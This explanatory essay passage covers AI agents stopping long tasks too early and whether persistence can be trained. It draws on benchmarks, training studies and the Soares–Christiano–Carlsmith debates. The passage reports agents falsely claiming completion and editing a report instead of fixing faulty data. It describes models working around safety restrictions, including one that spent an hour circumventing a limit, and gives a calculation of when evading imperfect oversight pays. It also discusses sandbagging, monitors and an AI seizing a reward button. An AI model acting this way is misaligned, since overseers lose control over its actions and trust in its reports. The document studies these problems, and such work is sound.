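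| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.9% | 34.1% | 51.4% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.3% | 21.3% | 78.6% | 8.1% |

Liu and colleagues looked at the failed runs in which the agent had chosen to submit a final answer. The share of these runs in which the agent submitted with less than a quarter of the goals met and more than half of its tool calls left was 2.4% on the shortest tasks and 54.0% on the longest.

This is strong evidence of early stopping, but it doesn't show what the agents could have achieved if they had continued, since some may have been stuck. When an agent failed a check on a goal, it passed within seven further checks 87.9% of the time on the shortest tasks and 73.0% on the longest. So agents also recovered from failures less often as tasks grew longer, though this rate fell much less steeply than the share of goals they met.

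The study also offers a partial comparison with Greenblatt's observation about context windows. When the context reached about 200,000 tokens, the software summarised older material, which is called compaction. After the researchers balanced the comparison by model, setting and task length, runs that reached compaction met 71.3% of their goals and averaged 1,159 tool calls, while runs that never reached it met 37.0% and averaged 303. Agents may stop to avoid compaction, but those that stop early for other reasons also never reach it. The researchers don't claim that compaction caused the difference.

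### Leaving a patient's case open

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on tasks closer to the delivery agent's. The tasks simulate 47 real cases in which advocates helped patients get care. In one, the agent must get a patient a walker by finding out which insurance plan pays, obtaining a prescription and placing an order. Clinics may not answer the first call, and deadlines can pass. Each agent could take up to 150 actions.

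Of the 1,053 runs that didn't reach every required outcome, 744 (71%) ended because the agent declared the case finished, and only 219 reached the action limit. Only 3% of the 744 contained no action that could change the patient's situation, so the agents had nearly always started the work. If all 744 had gone on to succeed, the overall completion rate would have risen from 47% to 84%, but this is an upper limit because many would have failed anyway.

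Blind reviewers also read the agents' final summaries. Of the 717 that clearly claimed completion, 32% came from incomplete runs. The rate ranged from 12% for Claude Opus 5 to 70% for the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The first two reviewers agreed only moderately, so small differences between models are unreliable.

Vasudevan and colleagues attribute most of the failures to trouble finding a route through the case. When they gave Gemini 3.7 Flash a route they had verified, the share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5%. For Muse Spark 1.2, it rose from 44.0% to 97.2%.

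This supports the ability explanation, especially since all 87 of Gemini's incomplete runs ended before the action limit. But a route also tells the agent which steps remain. Without a route, an agent can stop because it doesn't know what else the patient needs, can't work out how to get it, or doesn't look any further. The route removes all three causes at once. A better test of effort would tell the agent only to continue, as in the earlier two-run test.

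Lowering the models' reasoning setting, which limits how much they reason before acting, cut the same success rate to 10.6% for Gemini and 17.0% for Muse Spark. A model can therefore do much worse than its best by reasoning too little at each step, even if it never quits the task.

### Different reasons to stop

Some agents stop almost immediately rather than after a long struggle. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which the model qwen3.7-max was assigned a research project and ended after four turns and about 65 seconds. The model wrote a hypothesis, ran no experiments, and announced that it was stopping and ready for the next instruction. It may have been repeating a pattern from chat, where a user normally replies after each response.

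*Done, But Not Sure* (2026) studied agents that act in a simulated physical environment. Between 65% and 88% of their false reports of success came when they had made no measurable progress, such as moving closer to an object they needed. A nearly full context window probably does not explain these reports. The agents may not have checked their surroundings, or may have learned to report success almost regardless of what had happened.

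Other agents run out of time while still working. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) tested 17 models on computer tasks that averaged 89 minutes per run. Agents often timed out after making partial progress, and those that stopped voluntarily often did so because they had checked their work poorly. The best model passed 28.3% of the tasks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 77 tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed 48.1% of them, but only 16.8% of runs across all models passed. Runs can fail because of weak effort, lack of ability or lack of time, so these pass rates can't show how much better the agents would have done by persisting.

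Which model stops too early also seems to depend on the task and the software around the model. The blogger 0x4d44 found that Claude Opus 5 tended to stop, while GPT-5.6 Sol would spend all night on the same kind of goal. In *BABA-Bench*, however, Opus 5 reached all the required outcomes in 81.6% of its runs and Sol in 60.3%.

### Greenblatt's forecast

In April 2026, Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer one of the main obstacles to using AIs. He gave about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. He was more confident that stopping early for no good reason would improve than that overselling would.

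The forecast is about tasks as difficult for the models of 2027 as his tasks were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Improvement on a fixed set of tasks isn't enough to confirm it, because the same tasks become easier as models improve.

Anthropic's own figures suggest that its models now report their work more honestly. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that summarised the system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that the model gave dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But an honest summary can still describe unfinished work, and Sonnet 4.6 isn't one of the models Greenblatt mainly used.

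Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says it is the company's most aligned model so far on an automated audit. It also reports a surprising number of cases where the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Its executive summary gives no rate for unfinished tasks. Greenblatt had found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 much less aligned in his own use than their system cards led him to expect, so a favourable audit is weak evidence about work like his.

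Newer models can also persist too much. A commentary on a later card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, notes signs that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety measures to complete tasks. As models stop early less often, they may therefore over-persist more often.

Given the independent results, it is hard to argue that early stopping had disappeared by the second half of 2026. On *BABA-Bench*, 12% of Opus 5's clear claims of completion were false, and many agents in *SkillHorizon* stopped with most of their goals unmet. But *SkillHorizon* tested no Anthropic models, and neither study ran Opus 4.5 or 4.6 for comparison. The forecast could still come true by April 2027, and the 70% figure looks reasonable given the improvement in reporting. The 45% figure looks somewhat optimistic, since models still make false claims of completion on tasks that a program can check.

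Greenblatt also thought it very likely that similar problems would persist on work where human experts often disagree about quality. The benchmarks provide almost no evidence about this, because they rely on programs to check whether the agent succeeded.

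## Can persistence be trained directly, and can it go too far?

Trainers might improve an agent that stops with most of its goals unmet by rewarding effort itself, or by training it to copy the work of an agent that keeps going. Neither method needs the result of a six-month task, so success with either would count against the second premise. But extra effort helps only if the agent directs it well.

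### A bonus for searching

A search engine can miss the right page when the query uses the wrong name for something, so the searcher has to try aliases, dates and other wordings. In *LexiHorizon*, Nong, Wen and Liu (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model for this kind of searching and gave it a small bonus for each tool call, such as running a search or opening a web page.

A bonus for every call would encourage pointless calls, so the researchers tied it to the answer:

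bonus = min(0.005 × number of tool calls, 0.15) × answer reward

A judging model compares the answer with a reference and grades it 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the answer reward is 0.9 times that grade. An attempt with 20 tool calls gets a bonus of 10% of its answer reward, so a fully correct answer earns 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 and a half-correct one earns 0.495. A wrong answer earns nothing, however long the agent searched. The bonus stops growing at 30 calls and is never large enough to lift an answer above one with a better grade. Each detected repetition reduces the reward by 0.05, slightly more than ten extra calls can add.

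The bonus has the most effect on questions the model already answers reliably, where extra searching is least useful. This is because the training algorithm compares sixteen attempts at the same question, much as GRPO does. When all sixteen fail, no attempt earns a bonus. When five succeed, ten extra calls raise a successful attempt's advantage by only about 0.1, while the gap between success and failure is about 2. When all sixteen succeed, the bonus may be the only difference in their rewards. If eight made 10 calls and eight made 20, the longer attempts get an advantage of +1 and the shorter ones −1.

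It is unknown whether the bonus helped, because the researchers didn't test a version without it. The trained model beat the untrained one by 8.7 percentage points on XBench, a search benchmark, and by 3.9 and 2.1 points on two others. But the researchers had also enlarged the agent's context and changed what it kept there. They tested those two changes separately, but always with the bonus in place.

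One comparison suggests that the bonus wasn't enough by itself. In the full version, the agent sees all its own reasoning and past actions but the text of only its five latest tool results. This model averaged 54.9 tool calls on test questions. A model that had the same incentive to search but kept every result in view averaged 29.5, and its reward stayed largely flat during training. The bonus also can't directly account for most of the difference, because calls after the 30th add no bonus.

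### When the context runs out

Shrinking the context hurt performance more than removing the five-result limit did. Nong and colleagues gave the full version a budget of 128K tokens and trained another model with 64K. With the smaller budget, attempts kept hitting the token limit, then became much shorter and used fewer tools. The 64K model gave a valid answer 66.97% of the time, compared with 99.88% for the full version, and scored 22.8% on XBench, compared with 59.8%.

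The model trained with too small a budget scored far below the untrained model's 51.1%. Part of that drop may come from the smaller budget at test time rather than from what the model learned.

The limit may have taught the model to avoid long searches, because an attempt cut off before it answers earns no answer reward. Greenblatt suspected that the Claude models he used stopped early for a similar reason. This result gives his explanation some experimental support, though on a much smaller model.

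A preference for short searches can't be the whole explanation, however, because successful short searches would have kept earning rewards. In this run, the model stopped searching without learning to answer, and its reward fell almost to zero. The randomness of its choices also collapsed, which leaves few differences between attempts for training to learn from.

Trainers could give partial credit for work that the limit cuts off, as *KLong* did with its rubric, or leave such attempts out of the update. But if they leave them out, training would never penalize an agent for wandering until the limit.

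Sometimes an agent can best pursue a goal by dropping its current attempt and starting again. In one version of training, Nong and colleagues discarded an attempt once the agent had written 32,768 tokens and restarted it from the original question, up to three times. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points on one benchmark, fell by 2.3 on XBench and stayed the same on the third. These differences are small, but after this training the model produced fewer extremely long responses, even when tested without resets.

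### Copying longer attempts

Imitation is a more direct way to teach persistence, because the training examples can show what a more capable agent does after something goes wrong. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* varied how much of each example was used in training. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to copy about 59,400 recordings of DeepSeek-V3.2 working at a computer's command line. They trained one version on only the first 4K tokens of each recording, and others on up to 8K, 12K or 16K. Each version then made eight attempts at every task in a benchmark.

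| Part of each recording used | Successful attempts | Successes after an error | Successes without an error | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K tokens | 78 | 61 | 17 | 24 |
| 8K tokens | 97 | 72 | 25 | 25 |
| 12K tokens | 111 | 82 | 29 | 29 |
| 16K tokens | 110 | 83 | 27 | 26 |

The number of recoveries rose by about a third from 4K to 16K, while successes without any error rose by more than half. The increase in recoveries is therefore weaker evidence of persistence than it looks, because a model that had only become better at the tasks would also recover more often.

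Comparisons within a single task are more convincing. In one task, the agent has to repair an old Fortran program whose build always fails at first, so every success requires recovering from a failure. The 4K model succeeded in two of eight attempts and the 16K model in seven. The 8K model succeeded three times, and its runs were longer on average than the 16K model's, so the 16K model seems to have chosen better repairs and not just tried more of them.

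Another task involved a program that collects data from a web page. When the 4K model saw the effects of the bug, it sometimes decided they were acceptable, or edited the final report and left the faulty data alone. It never recovered after seeing the bug. Four of the 16K model's successes on this task were recoveries, one after 22 rounds of commands. Eight attempts per task is a small sample, but the 4K model's behaviour looks like ordinary under-persistence, and training on later parts of the recordings seems to have reduced it.

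The total levelled off after 12K because eleven tasks gained 18 successes while thirteen others lost 19. Successful runs also grew longer, from an average of 10.8 rounds to 12.7. The researchers call this over-persistence, and the overcorrected scripts described earlier fit that label. The losses could also have other causes. The later parts of the recordings are more varied and harder to predict, so the model may have learned them badly.

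Training in two stages avoided the plateau. The researchers trained the 8K model further on longer stretches of the recordings, using only the 75% of eligible recordings whose later parts the model predicted best. This produced 126 successes at 16K. Using all the eligible recordings produced 123, and using a random 75% produced 122, so most of the improvement over 110 came from the second stage of training, not the selection.

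These results show that training can make a model recover from errors more often, even without any reward for the outcome of a long task. However, the tasks took only tens of rounds, and the model learned from an agent that could already recover. The researchers used only recordings of completed attempts, so the model had few examples, if any, of an agent that recognised an impossible task, said so and stopped.

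### How many turns are enough?

An agent can't persist past the limit its trainers set on each attempt, but a generous limit can waste effort. *Elastic Horizon* trained a 7-billion-parameter model with limits from 10 to 80 turns to find the point at which more turns stop helping. On AppWorld, the benchmark of jobs across several apps, the score rose from about 17% with 10 turns to about 60% with 30 turns, then stayed level up to 60 turns. On the tool-use benchmark BFCL, the score was level between 20 and 50 turns.

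The useful length depends on the model as well as the task, so the researchers adjust the limit during training. They set a target by taking the length that covers 90% of recent successful attempts and adding ten turns, then move the current limit a tenth of the way towards it. If the limit is 50 and 90% of successes finish within 22 turns, the target is 32 and the next limit is 48.2. The limit settled within the range where scores had levelled off, whether it began at 10 or 50.

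A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 77.9% of AppWorld tasks, compared with 65.8% under a fixed limit of 50. On BFCL it reached 73.6%, compared with 68.8% under a fixed limit of 15, the better of the two fixed limits on that benchmark.

The method could reinforce an agent's habit of giving up too soon. If the delivery agent succeeds only at easy jobs, its successful attempts are short, and the limit shrinks until it leaves just ten spare turns for anything harder. The paper acknowledges two related problems. Successes may be too rare at first to guide the limit, and a single limit for every task may leave too few turns for hard ones.

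### Intermittent reward in animals

Psychologists have studied persistence without constant reward since the 1930s. In the partial reinforcement extinction effect, an animal that has received food for only some of its responses usually keeps responding longer after the food stops than one that received food every time. One explanation is that the animal has learned that unrewarded responses come before rewarded ones. Animal trainers usually reward every response at first and then gradually reward fewer, because an animal may stop responding if rewards become rare too quickly. A curriculum of gradually longer tasks follows a similar logic.

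Robert Eisenberger, in *Learned Industriousness* (1992), proposed that effort itself can become rewarding. If high effort repeatedly leads to a reward, he argued, effort comes to feel less unpleasant, and the person or animal then works harder on other tasks too. If language models responded similarly, rewarding persistence on hour-long tasks could increase it on much longer ones.

But sparse rewards don't make a model more persistent in the way they seem to make a rat more persistent. The rat remembers its earlier unrewarded attempts, while a model usually starts each rollout with no record of the previous ones. When every attempt in a group earns the same reward, GRPO makes no update, so the model neither loses its habits nor learns to tolerate failure. A rat also keeps learning after its food stops, whereas a deployed model's weights normally stay fixed. Finally, Eisenberger's explanation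 depends on effort feeling unpleasant, and nobody has established that it feels that way to a language model.

The comparison is more useful for failures within a rollout. A model trained on tasks where the first two fixes fail and the third works can learn that failure often comes before success.

### Sixteen hours and eleven days

The strongest current systems can already complete some very long tasks. In May 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of software tasks, so the true figure could be considerably higher.

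That is strong evidence of ability but only indirect evidence of effort. The 16 hours are human working time, and an agent might finish in one hour without meeting a serious setback.

A software project from the same month lasted much longer. Bun, which Anthropic owns, is a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how about 50 automated workflows in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator and an Anthropic employee, had estimated that this would take a small team of engineers a full year. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

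Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, and two others looked for faults, seeing only the changed code and not the reasoning behind it. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, writing the code took about two days. None of it worked yet, and fixing the compiler errors took roughly another 12 hours. In further workflows, Claude got individual commands running and then worked through the tests.

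Sumner says that Claude Code has used the Rust version since June. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) found a version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code that was newer than the latest numbered public release, and he took this as convincing support for the claim.

The port is good evidence that a current system can sustain a long project, but much weaker evidence that one model will keep trying for 11 days. Each workflow took the next item from a list, so when one copy of Claude finished, the software started more work. A test suite with a million assertions showed what still failed. Sumner also spent most of the 11 days reading the output and changing the workflows when something went wrong. For example, about two minutes into the main run, copies of Claude began interfering with one another's files, and he had to restrict the commands they could use.

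Much of the persistence in the Bun port came from software outside the model, as it did with MAKER's million-move puzzle. The port was far less mechanical than the puzzle, because the copies had to diagnose and repair faults that nobody had listed in advance. But its goal was unusually clear, since the new program had to do what the old one did. The delivery agent has no test suite to show which failures can still be fixed, and no fixed list of work to finish.

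### Effort in the wrong direction

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that kept going without this kind of external loop to restart it. OpenAI designed it to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction in their computing environment. This one often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way around it.

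In one case the model had two conflicting instructions about where to post its results. It followed the one the user had not intended and spent an hour getting past a restriction to do so. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and later restored it in a limited form with new safeguards.

On a simple measure of persistence, the new model was better than its predecessors, because it kept working where they stopped. Whether that was an improvement depends on what the effort was for and which limits applied. The delivery agent could go wrong in either respect:

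| | Little effort | Much effort |
|---|---|---|
| Towards fewer failed deliveries, within its permissions | Fixes the address parser and stops | Adds logging, writes to the manager again and tries a third fix |
| Towards something else, or beyond its permissions | Holds back awkward orders for a week to improve one report | Finds a way to install its changes during a release freeze |

Longer examples, a higher turn limit and a bonus for tool calls mainly affect how much effort an agent makes. The *LexiHorizon* bonus depends on the answer being at least partly right, but not on how the agent found it. If the delivery agent received a similar bonus for lowering the failure rate, it would earn as much for work during the release freeze as for work the company had allowed.

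Greater persistence can also lead training to reinforce the wrong behaviour. An agent that always stops at a restriction never produces a rollout in which it gets around one, so outcome training can't reward doing so. A more persistent agent starts to produce such rollouts. Suppose that after meeting a restriction it succeeds 20% of the time if it continues within its permissions and 60% of the time if it finds a way around. If success earns 1 and a reviewer gives 0 whenever they detect a violation, going around the restriction scores better on average unless the reviewer detects at least two thirds of violations. Giving detected violations −1 instead of 0 lowers that threshold to a quarter. The trainers therefore need better oversight as the agent becomes more persistent, even if its task hasn't changed.

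OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long rollouts, and that training them to remember instructions kept their behaviour within bounds for longer. This matters for the delivery agent, which might read about the release freeze in week one and write millions of tokens before the freeze begins. OpenAI also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of the work, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to an outcome the user wouldn't approve. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user.

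To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It reported no serious circumvention in several weeks after access resumed. The evidence is encouraging but modest, because this is the company's own account of a limited deployment and a model doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in a replay.

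A persistent agent also has to learn when to stop. The delivery agent's trainers could include simulated companies where the carrier causes all the remaining failures, and give full reward for a report that establishes this. Some agents would learn to blame the carrier too readily, so the trainers would also need matching cases where the company's own software is at fault and a third or fourth fix would work. Because the trainers know the cause of the failures in each simulation, they can score the decision to stop without waiting six months.

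## Does the ability to do long tasks bring the motivation with it?

If persistence came with ability, developers would only have to make the delivery agent good at long projects, and it would keep trying without separate training. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a claim close to this in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. He thinks that succeeding at long tasks and "wanting" are more or less the same thing.

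Soares says it would be a contradiction, or at least an extreme surprise, if AIs began to succeed at long tasks without showing more "wanting" in his behavioural sense, which means steering past obstacles to an outcome. A blender doesn't want to blend apples in this sense. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples, people might start to talk about its goals.

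His reason is that long plans keep running into obstacles. An agent that switches to a different target at each obstacle won't reliably reach its original one. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent has the same probability of returning to its goal after each setback, and completes the project only if it returns every time.

| Chance of returning after a setback | Projects completed, 5 setbacks | 20 setbacks | 200 setbacks |
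|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | 0% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 82% |

An agent that returns to its task 95% of the time does well on short projects but almost never completes the longest ones. If Soares is right, the worry about late rewards largely disappears, because a model couldn't become good at long tasks while giving up easily.

He also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that the target an AI pursues may not be the one its developers trained it to pursue. Evolution favoured people who had many descendants, but people ended up wanting good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and they invented birth control to have fewer children. So the delivery agent could be persistent and still work towards something other than reducing failed deliveries.

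### Good answers without a goal

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments. He argued that a system that is good at answering "Which action would maximise the expected amount of X?" may not want X. The test is to ask it about Y instead. If it answers that question just as well, it may only have a good general method for predicting the effects of actions.

The delivery agent's model could probably pass this test. If someone asks it how to reduce failed deliveries, it might suggest better logging. If someone asks how a saboteur would increase them, it could use the same knowledge of the address parser. Carlsmith makes the related point that someone could assess in five minutes, in exchange for a piece of candy, whether a long-term plan would achieve its goal.

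Another participant answered Christiano with an older comment in which Soares argued that nobody can write out a full plan for a large, chaotic world in advance. Suppose the delivery project has 20 points where one of three things can happen. A complete plan would have to cover 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, sequences of events, while an agent that reasons as it goes only has to handle the 20 events that occur. Soares concluded that a useful plan has to include something that keeps reasoning during the work.

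The participant who proposed hourly ratings replied that a program could ask the model again after each event which action would now be best. The participant compared such a model to a short-sighted employee whose manager cares about the long term. The manager keeps redirecting the employee, so the company reaches a distant goal that the employee never adopted. Someone objected that employees do want to satisfy their bosses. The participant agreed but doubted that this desire has to be long-term.

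Part of the dispute is about where to draw the boundary of the system. The language model might have no goal of its own, while the model and the program that keeps querying it together steer towards one. One of Soares's defenders called this wanting, since the post's title refers to wanting in general and not to hidden or uncontrollable wanting. Christiano objected that this definition was so broad that language models already wanted things whenever someone prompted them to pursue a goal, and people could change those wants by changing the prompt. He argued that the usual worries about AI depend on wants that people can't control or test so easily.

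For the delivery project, it makes little difference whether the goal belongs to the model or to the surrounding program, as long as the effort is supplied, but the program can't supply all of it. Each time the program prompts the model for the next step, the model can suggest the obvious one without looking for a better one, or answer that nothing useful remains. If that answer is false and the program accepts it, the project ends early. Under Christiano's separation of skill from goals, a model could therefore be able to find the third fix but not look for it.

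Christiano expects a system that gets high reward across many different contexts to want reward, or something that consistently accompanied reward in training. He expects this tendency to grow with general competence, and doesn't think it has much to do with long tasks in particular. If he is right, the length of task a model can complete is a poor guide to its effort, and what its graders rewarded is a better one.

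Christiano asked Soares's side for a task that AIs couldn't do before they became "want-y". Soares had mentioned writing a long series of books with plenty of foreshadowing, but Christiano pointed out that a writer can decide on the later events first and then add the hints. Another commenter gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI-written novels would win at least half of blind comparisons with random novels from an American bookshop and, if that happened, an 85% chance that systems roughly as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Others replied that nobody knew how to measure "tool-like". Persistence is easier to measure, since a tester can at least count how often an agent stops.

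### What a success shows

Soares's argument does show that a model that succeeds more often on longer tasks must also persist more on those tasks, unless software outside the model restarts it, as in the million-move puzzle and much of the Bun port. Suppose a project contains 20 setbacks, and stopping at any of them would end it. A model that completes half of such projects unaided must continue after a setback at least 96.6% of the time on average, because 0.966²⁰ is about one half. To complete half of the projects with 200 setbacks, it would have to continue at least 99.7% of the time.

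We can learn much less from the successful projects alone. A model that continues after a setback only half the time completes about 3% of projects with five setbacks. The records of the projects it completes show it continuing after every setback, so they look the same as those of a model that continues 99% of the time.

The 96.6% also applies only to the kind of project in the sample. Suppose those projects were software conversions with a test suite, and the same model continues after 60% of setbacks when it writes an analysis that no program can check. It would almost never complete an analysis with 20 setbacks, even if it had the skill to overcome every one.

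A failure also doesn't show that effort was missing. A model that continues after 97% of setbacks, and always finds a solution when it does, completes 54% of projects with 20 setbacks. A model that never stops but can solve only 97% of its setbacks has the same completion rate. Distinguishing a lack of effort from a lack of skill therefore requires something like the earlier two-run test.

### If someone can check the result

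Carlsmith hypothesizes that, with rare exceptions, if a model is capable of a task and people can check whether it has done the task, they can get the model to do it with existing training methods. He limits this "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis to models that are not wildly superhuman. Sandbagging usually means performing badly on purpose, but Carlsmith includes models that don't know they could do better, so the hypothesis also covers an agent that stops too early out of habit.

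His example is a computer that can display a blue banana only if someone has hacked it. The trainers don't know how to hack it, but they can see whether the banana appears. They can reward the model when it does, and if the model has the necessary knowledge, training should get it to use that knowledge.

Carlsmith was unsure whether the hypothesis is true. If the model never produces the banana and the trainers can't show it how, they have no success to reinforce. He therefore gave a weaker version, limited to tasks that people can do, because trainers can demonstrate the right behaviour on those tasks instead of waiting for the model to produce it by chance.

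Critics pointed out that the hypothesis also depends on what "capable" means. If a model counts as capable only when a little training gets it to do the task, the hypothesis is true by definition. To avoid this, one commenter suggested counting a model as capable if training on at most 1,000 good demonstrations, which might be purely hypothetical, would make it do the task. People trying to get the model to do the task could then spend far more, perhaps 1% of its original training cost, but wouldn't necessarily have any such demonstrations.

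The failure rate in month six is checkable in Carlsmith's sense, since his definition allows for many people doing expensive and time-consuming evaluations. But a check that settles whether a project succeeded may still be useless for training. The hypothesis relies on checkable results putting steady pressure on the model, and a six-month project provides only two updates a year, which is hardly any pressure. More computing power, such as 1% of a training budget, doesn't help, because customers still take six months to place their orders. Carlsmith suggests that AI assistants could widen the range of tasks people can check. Assistants could trace why the failure rate fell, but that would shorten only the analysis at the end of the project.

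The suggested definition of capability also becomes hard to apply. With one engineer on each project, 1,000 demonstrations of a six-month project would take 500 years of work. Trainers could cut existing records into pieces, as Liu and colleagues did with their 12-hour attempts, but then they couldn't tell whether the model or the cutting had caused a failure to learn.

Trainers might still be able to teach persistence indirectly. In the discussion of the hypothesis, one commenter hoped that strong training against underperformance on ten kinds of task might remove the tendency to underperform on a much wider range. To apply this to persistence, trainers could choose ten kinds of work that can be checked quickly, reward the model for carrying on usefully after failures, and rely on the habit carrying over to six-month projects.

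The trainers could then use late outcomes to test the training. Suppose the original agent succeeds in 10% of delivery projects and the retrained one in 40%. About 15 projects with each agent would be enough to make the difference twice its standard error, and the trainers could run all 30 at once and have the answer in six months. If the habit didn't carry over, however, they would learn little from the 30 results about how to fix it.

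### The Moon landings

In his essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith argued that long-term results take a lot of serial time to collect and can be scarce. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI designs that resemble the human brain, replied in the comments that people went to the Moon without training on Moon landings, using the same brains that people have had for millennia. He thought Carlsmith's argument would also prove that nobody could decide to make a billion dollars and succeed.

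Byrnes illustrated this with a reward button. A person gives an AI an account containing $100,000 and promises to press the button if they can later withdraw $1 billion from it. Before pressing it, the person waits a year to check for lawbreaking or other tricks. They don't need to know how to run a business, because they only have to judge the result.

Carlsmith replied to check his understanding of Byrnes's picture. In his summary, people can evaluate most things by waiting to see whether they fail, and developers automate long tasks by giving AIs the long-term goal of human approval. Byrnes described it differently. A person wants something done and is careful to press the button only when things have turned out well. The agent is motivated by the prospect of the button being pressed, and it can make and carry out long-term plans.

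These conditions already include both ability and motivation, so the example can't show that one produces the other. It does show that the reward doesn't have to train the agent at every step if the agent can plan and expects the reward. *Reward button alignment* gives an everyday case. Someone who has enjoyed a restaurant meal once can book a table and work out which bus to take during roadworks, without first making thousands of rewarded trips.

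The post is about a future AI that works like a brain. The AI first learns how the world works. The developers then remove or weaken its competing drives and press the button a few times while it watches, so that it comes to want the button pressed, much as a person gets hooked on a drug. The post acknowledges that AlphaZero needed millions of rewards to get very good at Go, but denies that this is a general limit on reinforcement learning. It also calls the plan terrible, because a sufficiently capable AI would try to seize the button.

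Today's language models differ from this imagined AI. GRPO changes a model's weights after a reward, but this doesn't necessarily make the model expect or seek further rewards. Byrnes's agent, like the rats, also keeps learning while it works, which a deployed model normally doesn't. Carlsmith has conceded that if current methods prove broadly inadequate for sophisticated work, their replacements may undermine some of his essay's assumptions.

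The human record is also less clear than the slogan suggests. Before the first Moon landing, NASA flew 16 crewed missions in its Mercury and Gemini programmes and another four in Apollo. None lasted more than two weeks, and each tested something that a landing would need. This looks a lot like a curriculum of gradually harder tasks with quick results. Many thousands of people did the work, most of them on much shorter assignments that a manager checked, so the programme is also partly evidence for task decomposition.

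In another online discussion, a former philosophy instructor observed that people who do research projects well have usually done a few of similar length before. His students had written only short essays, and they struggled with long projects that required serious reading. He attributed people's ability to learn from just a few examples to their general efficiency with data, not to anything special about long tasks. His opponent still thought that people can often take on a task larger than any they have done by learning from it as they go, in a way that AIs don't.

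The Moon landings show that some learners can persist at a task without first seeing many outcomes from it. They are much weaker evidence that a language model could do the same. A NASA engineer who kept going after a failed test had decades of experience in which further effort had fixed earlier failures. A model may have read about thousands of such cases, but it is uncertain how far reading about perseverance can replace practising it.

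### Three ways effort could relate to ability

Effort may simply rise with ability, as Soares suggests. It may instead depend on the instructions a model receives and on habits from its general training, which would fit the view of a model as something a surrounding program keeps redirecting. Or effort may improve faster on tasks where graders can recognise good work.

| | Effect of telling newer models to continue | Where effort improves | Best remedy for early stopping |
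|---|---|---|---|
| Effort rises with ability | Shrinks on all kinds of work | On easy-to-check and hard-to-check work alike | A more capable model |
| Effort follows instructions and general training | Stays large where the original instructions were vague | Wherever instructions are clear, including hard-to-check work | Clearer instructions, or practice at persisting on short tasks |
| Effort lags on hard-to-check work | Shrinks on easy-to-check work but stays large elsewhere | Mainly on easy-to-check work | Better grading |

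Some evidence suggests that effort rises with ability. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* used its small tests to predict how well agents would do on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. An adaptability test based on developmental psychology correlated with SWE-bench scores at 0.95, and three other tests correlated at more than 0.8. The researchers call these results preliminary. Stronger models tend to beat weaker ones on almost any test, so high correlations don't show that one capacity produces the other. SWE-bench also uses programs to check solutions, so it can't show what happens on work that programs can't check.

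The earlier comparison of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is also some evidence against a simple version of this view, because which model ranked higher depended on the kind of task. If ability brought a fixed amount of effort with it, the ranking should depend less on the task. But a blogger's impressions and one benchmark are thin evidence, and *BABA-Bench* measures skill as well as effort.

Instructions and general training clearly have some influence, as KLong's much longer attempts after imitation training suggest. But clear instructions aren't always enough, as Greenblatt found when he told Opus 4.5 to remove the old code.

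The participant who compared models to short-sighted employees limited his argument to the agents of 2023, whose ability to pursue goals came mostly from prompts and programs that people had written and could understand. He said the argument would no longer hold if developers used a lot of reinforcement learning and most of an agent's power came from that. Developers now train agents heavily with reinforcement learning, so habits that earned reward in training can conflict with an agent's instructions.

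A lag on hard-to-check work fits Greenblatt's reports best, and the earlier scoring example shows how grading could produce it. Carlsmith expects a similar divide in research. He is especially optimistic about automating work that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods, and less optimistic about conceptual work. The weakness of this explanation is that hard-to-check work is often also hard to do. A model may write a vague essay on a conceptual question because it didn't try or because it couldn't do better, and readers who disagree about what makes a good essay can't easily tell which.

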